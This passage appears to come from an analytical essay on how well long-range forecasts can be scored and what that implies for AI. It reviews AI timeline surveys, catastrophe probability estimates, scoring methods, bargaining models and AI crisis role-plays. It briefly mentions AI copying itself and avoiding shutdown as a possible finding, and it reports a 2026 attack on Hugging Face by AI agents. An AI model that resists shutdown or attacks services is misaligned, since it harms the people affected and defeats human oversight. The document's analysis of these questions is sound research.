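Few other long-range forecasts are suitable for scoring. For Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts that could show how well people predict events ten or more years ahead, and found that many were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise but gave no probability, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Nobody can measure calibration without probabilities,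 and few of the old studies offered a simple baseline for comparison.

Muehlhauser also commissioned a study of old forecasts but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. He thought Tetlock's work came closest to what he wanted, and in 2023 he added a reference to the 25-year results.

Studies of technology forecasts report very different success rates, partly because they score the forecasts differently. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, some of them from a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged the forecasts, and their overall accuracy was "quite high". Kott and Perconti also cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded.

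Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted date, within six years either way for a forecast 20 years ahead. Kott and Perconti accepted any technology that existed somewhere by 2020, even as a tested prototype. A device that arrived 15 years early would pass Kott and Perconti's test but fail Fye's. Kott and Perconti also treated statements that something was possible by 2020 as predictions that it would happen, so their result is better evidence of whether writers can foresee what is feasible than of whether they can predict when it will happen.

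Accuracy also depends on the subject. Kott and Perconti describe a review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting AI, though steady improvement in hardware may have made computing unusually easy to forecast in those years.

Reviews of individual futurists disagree. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, had researchers score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises his verdict as "quite bad". Neither review settles how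 accurate futurists are, because the two covered different people and used different graders.

Statistical forecasts are easier to test. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, extended past cost trends for 53 technologies and compared the results with later costs. In their basic model, each year's cost changes by a steady percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The typical error after τ years is

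K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ²/m term is there because a short record gives only a rough idea of the trend. If yearly shocks are about 10% and the record has 15 yearly changes, the forecast will typically be off by about 30% after five years and by a factor of two after 20.

An error of that size is tolerable when the trend is strong. Farmer and Lafond gave only a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Forecasters could apply the same method to the cost of computing power, but it doesn't predict what AI systems will do with that power.

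### Slow variables in AI

The nuclear questions suited long-range forecasting because researchers could list the candidate countries, few of them changed status, and those that did needed things that specialists could watch for years beforehand. Some AI questions share these features to different degrees.

| AI question | Closest match | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which countries will make advanced AI chips? | Nuclear status | "Advanced" needs a fixed definition |
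| How many AI chips will the world produce? | Technology cost trends | War or export bans could cut supply |
| Which states will have a developer able to train a leading model? | Nuclear status, in part | The standard keeps rising |
| Which firms will be able to? | Borders | Mergers, investors and staff moves |
| When will AI do most AI research? | None | No past cases |

Chip-making is the closest match. A country that wants to make its own advanced chips needs specialised machines, experienced engineers and factories that take years to build, and outsiders can see much of this. The global supply is more exposed to sudden shocks because so much production is in Taiwan. Anyone forecasting chip supply 20 years ahead is therefore also forecasting borders, and specialists had no advantage on the 1997 border questions, which included China and Taiwan.

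Forecasters could use the nuclear checklist, with only small changes, to predict which states will be able to train leading models. They would check whether a state has the chips, electricity and researchers, whether it thinks it can't rely on foreign models, whether guaranteed access to an ally's models would satisfy it, and whether export controls could stop it. But a bomb that would have made a country a nuclear power in 1960 would still do so today, while a model that led the field two years ago may now be ordinary. The number of states able to match today's best models will probably grow quickly as costs fall, but the number able to match the best models of 2036 might hardly change. Question writers would therefore have to choose which standard to use. They would also need a public test to replace the nuclear explosion.

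Firms change faster than states, since an investor can create a serious competitor or abandon one within a year. Forecasting questions about firms can still be useful, but over shorter periods. If the share of leading AI firms that changes in two years is as large as the share of borders that changed in 25, a two-year question about those firms may be about as hard as a 25-year question about borders.

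Benchmark scores and time horizons don't fit at all, because they change with almost every major release. The automation of AI research doesn't fit either, because there are no earlier cases from which a specialist could have learned the warning signs.

Tetlock and colleagues have suggested a new long-range tournament running from 2024 to 2049. A similar tournament could include questions about chip-making and leading AI developers, with forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years. In the earlier data, the group that did better at five years also lost accuracy more slowly afterwards, so five-year scores might indicate early which forecasters to trust. The scores would need to cover many more changes than in the nuclear questions, where the five-year comparison depended on Pakistan.

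## Estimates of AI's arrival and of catastrophe that cannot yet be scored

Tetlock waited 25 years to score his forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders. A forecast that machines will outdo people at every task by 2047 has about as long to run, and one about human extinction by 2100 has much longer. Researchers have collected many such forecasts, but until the outcomes are known, they can only compare different groups' answers, check them for consistency and see how much they change with the wording of the question.

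### Dates for advanced AI

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace and colleagues reported the third survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the fourth, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table compares these results with the latest medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and from Metaculus's list of AGI questions.

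| Group | Target | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
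| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |

AI Impacts asked some researchers about tasks (high-level machine intelligence) and others about occupations (full automation of labour). An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later in the 2023 survey and 56 years later in the 2024 survey. Since each question went to different people, no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a typical researcher who was asked about tasks would probably have given a date decades later if asked about occupations. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as nanny or priest,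 that they can't imagine a machine doing.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people report the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. It proposes combining the two into a single estimate. That would make it harder to pick the more convenient date, but would also blend two answers that can't both be right.

Smaller differences in wording matter too. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone will have a given chance of being feasible, and others for the chance that it will be feasible by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey, but framing is unlikely to explain this change because the later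 rounds repeated the earlier wording. The change is better evidence that opinion has shifted than any single date is of when the machines will arrive.

The 2024 survey had a response rate of 10%, and its authors think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Her team checked the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. Such checks can only compare groups the team could identify before the survey, so they can't determine whether people worried about AI were more likely to respond.

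The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it does. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 80%. Assuming AGI does arrive by 2100, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

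The median expert's answers therefore imply only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050. That chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is seven years later than the date people are likely to quote, though the estimate is rough because multiplying the medians of two questions doesn't always give the median of the combined estimates.

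Metaculus's date for the first general AI system is 18 years earlier than the panel experts' date of 2050. The panel's definition is stricter in that it covers every sector, but Metaculus requires a robotics test as well as the two-hour Turing test, so the definitions don't fully account for the difference. Different people also answered the two questions, but general forecasting skill doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the panel's superforecasters gave nearly the same date as its experts.

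The panel also answered a question closer to transformative AI, using the writer Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by importance. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank at least as high as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and superforecasters gave 32%. Both figures are well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the experts' other answers imply. These forecasts are compatible because AI could transform society before it outperforms professionals in every office job. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance about twice as much as experts did.

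### Probabilities of catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
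| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts in the first two rows specialised in AI. They put the probability of AI-caused extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did. Superforecasters expected AGI to arrive later, but this explains only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the chance of AI extinction at about 0.2%. When they supposed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate rose to 1%, still only a third of the specialists' figure.

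According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would let them converge on good predictions, but after four months of discussion they had not. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only at long range, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding also has an explanation other than bias, since someone who thinks the danger will come from much more capable systems should give higher probabilities to later dates.

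The median estimate from AI researchers in the 2024 survey was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier and higher than the median from the tournament's specialists. The researchers' question was broader, because it also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that headlines about the 2023 survey reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, leaving out disempowerment. The researchers also disagreed widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the 2024 quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

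A looser definition of catastrophe can raise the estimates much further. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The tournament's AI specialists had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.35%. A catastrophe in the later study could mean a million deaths (about 0.01% of humanity), $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, whereas the tournament required the deaths of 10% of humanity.

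The format of an answer can matter more than any of this. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, reports that the median was 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. The examples may have had more effect than the switch to odds, and specialists may be less suggestible than the public. Still, Karger admits in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

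### Scoring forecasters against one another

To reward careful answers about 2100, the tournament used intersubjective scoring, in which participants gave their own answers and predicted one another's. If the superforecasters' median was 0.4%, someone who had predicted a median of 0.5% scored better than someone who had predicted 5%. The rationale is that careful people with the same evidence should give answers close to the truth, so a forecaster who works out the truth will also predict their answers well.

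The method works less well if the group shares an error. Suppose everyone has read the same mistaken article. Participants who repeat its conclusion will score well, and one who spots the mistake will score well only if she predicts that the others missed it. She can still report her own view separately, but nothing rewards her for getting it right.

Participants with good intersubjective scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on these scores, the median probability of AI extinction was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. This pattern may not reflect better forecasting, because people often assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave AI extinction a low probability, so anyone who shared that view could predict the group well without special skill. Some evidence suggests that people with good intersubjective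 scores also do well on short-range questions, but nobody has been able to check whether this holds for forecasts decades ahead.

The scores are more useful for showing whether people understand their opponents. The most worried participants overestimated others' forecasts, which suggests that some of them didn't realise how unusual their views were.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with this approach. It gave its expert panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each one best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the experts had predicted a share of votes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* argues that nobody can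 derive the experts' probabilities from such a question.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. If the score is the squared error, her best answer is the average share she expects, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. If the score is the unsquared error, her best answer is 10%, the share she thinks most likely. Neither answer matches the 20% chance she gives the scenario. The institute corrected its wording after the criticism, but it can't correct the answers of people who misread the question, as at least one superforecaster said he had.

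The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because it asks for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree. The answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. For example, an expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit that it has arrived should give a later year.

### What would change people's minds

Since open discussion had changed little, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise in 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who doubted the danger. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They call the doubtful group "sceptics", but "doubters" avoids confusion with people who are sceptical of forecasting. Nine of the doubters were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff at the project's funder,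 Open Philanthropy, and by the wider effective altruism community.

Over eight weeks, the median doubter spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the doubters' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they hadn't changed their estimates because of the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

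The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The doubters said a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory had. The concerned group would worry less if AI progressed for several more years without developing these abilities.

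Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expect this kind of question to close only about 5% of the gap. An invented example shows why so little. A concerned person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% gives the dangerous finding a 60% chance, and would raise the risk estimate to 22% if it happened and lower it to 17% if it didn't. A doubter who puts the risk at 0.12% gives the finding a 20% chance, and would move to 0.4% if it happened and 0.05% if it didn't. If the true chance of the finding is 40%, midway between their estimates, the concerned person will on average end up at 19% and the doubter at about 0.2%. The gap of about 20 percentage points shrinks by about one.

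In this example, the gap is expected to shrink only because the two sides disagree about how likely the finding is. If both had given it the correct probability, any narrowing after one answer would, on average, cancel out the widening after the other. A good crux therefore has to matter to both sides and divide their short-range expectations. Benchmark progress and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, which helps explain why the AI results from the 2022 tournament have done little to settle the argument about risk.

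The two groups often needed different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about research on keeping AI under control, while the doubters' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is at least close to what the doubters had in mind, so repeating the exercise now would test whether people update as they said they would. Both groups also said they would learn a good deal from whether their peers changed their minds, which could make either group slow to update if everyone waits for others to do so first.

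The doubters and the concerned participants had similar expectations about AI's abilities. The median doubter gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the doubters expected this in 2450.

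When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes other than extinction, such as a large fall in population or well-being, the median probabilities were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the doubters. This suggests that much of the dispute is about timing. But the medians may also be close because the question covers many more outcomes, or because people who have little idea what will happen in a thousand years give middling probabilities.

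The remaining disagreement was partly about reference classes. The doubters started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which gives a base rate that makes catastrophe this century look very unlikely. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. A base rate from those cases makes catastrophe look likely. Forecasters have no count of past AI catastrophes to help them choose between the two.

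### What years without a catastrophe can show

A record of zero events still limits how high the risk can have been. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk had been *f* in each of the 81 years since, independently, the chance of such a record would be (1 − f)⁸¹. This falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%

A statistician would therefore reject any constant yearly risk above 3.6% at the 95% level. For AI, a natural starting point is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That gives only four years instead of 81, so a statistician using the same formula would reject only a yearly risk above about 53%.

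The true risks could be far below these upper limits. The last column of this table shows how much more likely each record is at a yearly risk of 0.1% than at 10%.

| Record | Years | Highest yearly risk not rejected | Support for 0.1% over 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No nuclear weapon used in war | 81 | 3.6% | About 4,700 to 1 |
| No AI catastrophe | 4 | 53% | 1.5 to 1 |

The AI record helps even less in choosing between the groups in the adversarial collaboration. The concerned group's 20% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, is about 0.3% a year. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore almost as likely if the concerned group is right as if the doubters are. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now give the doubters a 50.3% chance.

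The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. That is only roughly true of nuclear weapons, since arsenals, alliances and the number of nuclear states have changed, but in each of the 81 years at least one government could have destroyed a city. The language models of 2022 probably couldn't have caused a catastrophe however badly they behaved, so the early years of the AI record are almost no evidence about systems that could. If the risk had doubled every year, the four-year record would be enough to rule out only a risk above about 87% in the latest year. Better safeguards could also make future risk lower than past risk, and we couldn't learn that from the record either.

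Estimating the risk of extinction from history is also difficult because people can only observe a history in which humanity has survived, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence of low risk, but the problem doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes, which would leave many people to record them.

### How much weight the estimates deserve

Superforecasters have the best general record, and they may have less at stake. A commenter on Rosenberg and colleagues' summary argues that people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. The commenter was answering another reader, who had suggested that the concerned group relies on long theoretical arguments because it has to argue against historical precedent. The commenter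 accepts this but thinks that long chains of argument about the future are usually wrong, and so counts it against the concerned group that its arguments did not persuade good forecasters. Both points seem right, because having to argue against precedent explains why the arguments are long but doesn't make their steps more reliable.

However, superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that closed within months. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* notes that we don't know whether this skill extends to long-range forecasts, and finds none of the published aggregates reliable. The superforecasters gave their 0.38% estimate just before ChatGPT's release, and they underestimated the AI progress that followed. They have since revised their forecasts upward on other AI questions, which suggests that they might now give a different number.

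There is more reason to trust specialists on when advanced AI will arrive than on whether it will cause a catastrophe. AI researchers know what current methods can do and where they fail, and the tournament's experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the benchmark results that occurred. Nuclear specialists also forecast better than generalists over 25 years, but they could learn from many earlier weapons programmes, while AI specialists have no previous AI catastrophe to study. Estimates also depend on which specialists we ask. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those in universities were more doubtful about explosive growth than those in the leading laboratories. Laboratory staff may know more about unreleased systems, but people who expect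 explosive growth may also be more likely to take jobs there.

We can't use recent accuracy to decide which group to trust. In the 2022 tournament, there was almost no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the people who answered its survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks, and that their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. According to Epoch AI, three-quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. But someone who expected the same milestone in 2050 could have made the same benchmark forecasts for 2025, so the results don't help us choose between the two views.

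The exact figures for catastrophe seem best read as opinion, because they change too much with wording and with who is asked. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, came close to this view in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as calling a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", and also as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Arrival dates, which some people would also treat as opinion, deserve somewhat more weight because forecasters can check them against measured progress along the way.

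The estimates still carry some information as opinions. Many of the doubters in the adversarial collaboration thought their own probabilities were worryingly high, though far below the concerned group's. A safeguard that halved the risk would remove 0.06 percentage points if the doubters are right and 10, about 170 times as much, if the concerned group is right. Governments could justify a cheap safeguard with either figure. Whether they could justify a very expensive one, such as a long halt to AI development, could depend on which figure they used, and nobody yet has a track record that would justify choosing one over the other.

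## Bargaining models, role-play and scenarios

Forecasters with no past cases to count can try to work out what the people involved will choose. A bargaining model calculates how a negotiation will end from what each party wants and how much influence it has. In role-play, people act as the parties and make the decisions themselves. Scenario planners write several possible futures and ask what a government would need to do in each. These methods look well suited to advanced AI because much depends on what a few governments and companies choose to do in situations they have never faced.

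### Bueno de Mesquita's model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita published the first version of his bargaining model in 1980, and CIA analysts later used it. Experts supply three numbers for each actor in a dispute: the position it argues for on a single scale, its potential influence over the others, and how much priority it gives the issue.

Suppose a government and two AI developers are negotiating over how many months outside testers should have with a new model before its release. These numbers are invented:

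| Actor | Position (months) | Influence | Stake | Influence × stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government | 12 | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Larger developer | 2 | 60 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Smaller developer | 6 | 50 | 60 | 3,000 |

The starting point is the average position, weighted by influence and stake:

starting point = Σ (influence × stake × position) / Σ (influence × stake)

This gives 66,000 / 12,000, or 5.5 months. The government has the most influence but is busy with other things, so it counts for no more than the smaller developer. If an accident raised its stake from 30 to 90, the starting point would move to 7.7 months.

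In the next step of the older version of his model, which Bueno de Mesquita (2011) describes in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, each actor considers whether to challenge each of the others. Suppose the larger developer demands that the smaller one accept two months. The model treats the smaller developer's stake, here 60%, as the probability that it resists. If it resists, the outcome depends on how much support each side has. Every actor backs whichever position is closer to its own, and in this example the choice makes a difference of four months to each of them. The larger developer therefore has a weight of 6,000 against a combined 6,000 on the other side, which gives it a 50% chance of winning. Its overall chance of getting its way is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%.

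The larger developer compares this prospect with leaving its rival alone, since the rival might change its position anyway. The model then repeats the calculation from the rival's point of view. If both expect to gain from a confrontation, they clash. If they agree on who is stronger, the weaker one moves some or all of the way to the stronger one's position. The actors start the next round from their new positions, and the rounds continue until the model predicts a settlement.

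The newer version adds a fourth number for each actor, its flexibility, which runs from 0 (it refuses any compromise) to 100 (it would accept any deal). Actors are unsure whether a rival prefers coercion to compromise and whether it would fight back, and they update their beliefs as the rounds go on. But they know one another's positions, influence and stakes, so the model leaves out much of the private information that Gartzke blames for failed bargains.

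### The model's record

The most often quoted figure for the model's accuracy, 90%, comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. According to Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, Feder had used the model well over a thousand times. The Hoover Institution quotes him as saying that the forecasts in the CIA's test were made before the events.

The model and the analysts who supplied its numbers were both right about 90% of the time, so that figure is little help in judging what the model added. Feder's comparison of exact hits is more useful. The model scored them about 60% of the time, and the analysts half as often. Bueno de Mesquita admits that most such assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

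Tetlock objected that a 90% hit rate is no achievement if the questions are easy, like whether it will rain in Phoenix, or if the model also raises many false alarms. Bueno de Mesquita replied in *Judging Judgment* (2010) with a list of the questions, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. His forecast on Iran was good. In 1984 he named Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as the men who would dominate its politics, and five years later Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. The list shows that the questions weren't trivial, but it doesn't show how well a simple rule would have answered them.

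Tetlock also suspected that the model did no better than an average of the experts' views. Bueno de Mesquita's own tests on European Union decisions partly confirm this. The table gives the errors for nine decisions as a percentage of the scale.

| Method | Median error | Mean error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer model | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Weighted average of starting positions | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| Older model | 18.5 | 21.5 |
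| Newer model, everyone equally flexible | 10.1 to 16.0 | about 22 |

The older model, which Feder assessed, did worse than a simple average of its own inputs. The political scientist Christopher Achen had already found, across 162 EU decisions, that this average did at least as well as any of the more complex models in the comparison. Bueno de Mesquita replies that EU members bargain repeatedly and trade favours, whereas he built his models for disputes in which actors can coerce one another. His newer model beat the average on both mean and median error when he had an expert's estimate of each actor's flexibility. Without those estimates, its mean error was almost twice the average's, while its median error was smaller or larger depending on how he measured influence. The test covered only nine decisions, whose outcomes were already known.

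Bueno de Mesquita also used the newer model, with data from 1980, to predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. Predicting no change was more accurate in the 1980s, and the model was more accurate afterwards. He argues that countries later moved towards what the model had predicted. But he ran the test after the wave of democratisation that followed the Cold War, and any model that predicted a general drift towards democracy would have produced much the same pattern.

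Outsiders have found the model hard to check because Bueno de Mesquita did not publish its code, which belongs to his former firm. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith rebuilt the older version from his papers. They tried it on a European dispute in which ten governments had asked to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars by four, seven or ten years.

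| Source of forecast | Delay in years |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted average of starting positions | 7.4 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's model | 8.35, or 9.05 after longer talks |
| Reconstruction, first round | 8.4 |
| Reconstruction, second to fifth rounds | 9.9 |
| Actual outcome | 8.83 |

In this case the original model did beat the average. But the reconstruction's forecast did not stabilize. It dropped to 7.4 years in the sixth round and was back at 9.6 by the eighth, so the result depends on the round at which one stops. Changing the assumed chance that an unchallenged rival stays put also reversed some of the countries' prospects. On another of Bueno de Mesquita's published examples, the reconstruction gave very different results from his. Scholz and his co-authors concluded that it would be premature to build on the model.

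They may have misread some of the papers, which contradict one another in places. They also couldn't reconstruct how Bueno de Mesquita collects his numbers from experts, because he hasn't described it in the open literature. How he collects them may matter more than the game theory. Feder thought the way analysts supplied the data helped them avoid assuming the future would look like the past. Anyone who wants to forecast a negotiation over AI could ask experts for the same numbers and simply take the weighted average.

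### Role-play and analogies

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green tested whether knowing game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, helps people predict real conflicts. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts about six conflicts, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as labour, commercial and civil disputes. Other participants read the same kind of description as the game theorists and picked the most likely decision without any special method. They were right 27% of the time, no better than chance. Others role-played the opposing sides, and the decision they reached served as the forecast.

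In that study, role-play was more accurate than the game theorists, who were more accurate than unaided judgement. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting*, extended the comparison to eight conflicts and found that the game theorists were no longer more accurate than unaided judgement. Green and Armstrong (2007) then had experts use *structured analogies* on eight conflicts. The experts listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was, and matched each case's outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator derived the forecast from their answers.

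| Method | Correct forecasts |
| --- | --- |
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Students, unaided | 32% |
| Experts, unaided | 32% |
| Experts, structured analogies | 46% |
| The same, with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |
| Role-play | 62% |

An example from Tetlock suggests why game theorists might do so badly. The *Financial Times* once asked its readers to guess a number between 0 and 100, offering a prize for the guess closest to two-thirds of the average. If everybody else guesses at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is 33. If everybody works that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to zero, the game-theoretic answer. The readers' guesses averaged about 18. Bueno de Mesquita objects that they were playing a different game, in which a guess of zero might have meant sharing the prize with a crowd. On either account, a forecaster has to know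 how real people will approach the problem. Role-players show this directly, because they have to respond to each other.

In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that the design of Green's first study had favoured the game theorists. He thought their lead over unaided judgement might be illusory, and the later result is consistent with this view. However, Armstrong worked with Green, so his criticism is not independent.

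The small number of conflicts is a more serious weakness. The 62% comes from 105 role-plays of eight conflicts, or about 13 for each. If results within a conflict had a correlation of 0.3, the 105 role-plays would provide about as much information as 23 independent forecasts. The 31-point gap between role-play and game theory would probably remain after allowing for this, but the exact percentages could easily have been different with another eight conflicts.

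The participants also chose from a list of possible decisions. Someone who writes such a list after the event knows that it includes the decision actually made, and may describe the conflict in a way that hints at the outcome. Nobody could be sure that a list written for a future crisis over AI included the right decision.

Green and Armstrong did not assign direct experience at random, so the 60% figure for the best-prepared experts may partly reflect better forecasting skill or more familiar conflicts. Few people could have comparable experience for advanced AI. A specialist may have worked on nuclear treaties or export controls, but no one has direct experience of a government negotiating over systems that can do most human work. Role-play doesn't require such a precedent, but the players must understand the people they represent.

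### Exercises about advanced AI

RAND has run a series of role-plays called "Day After AGI", in which players act as senior US officials at a National Security Council meeting. They recommend a response to a crisis that may also be an early sign of a transformative AI future. Girven, a member of RAND's team, counts 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. The sessions took up more than 1,400 player hours in all, which implies about 13 players in each.

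RAND's reports on the exercises draw lessons for policymakers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers one scenario, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of another. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers an exercise about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. That exercise had ten runs and 119 participants, including senior officials.

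In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI ran a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, describes its findings as preliminary and urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

These exercises can't be scored the way Green's were. His role-players acted out conflicts that real people had already settled, so he could compare their decisions with the real ones. The AI crises are invented, and RAND's players recommend what the government should do, which may differ from what it would do. RAND's players are also all on the same side, whereas Green's faced an opponent.

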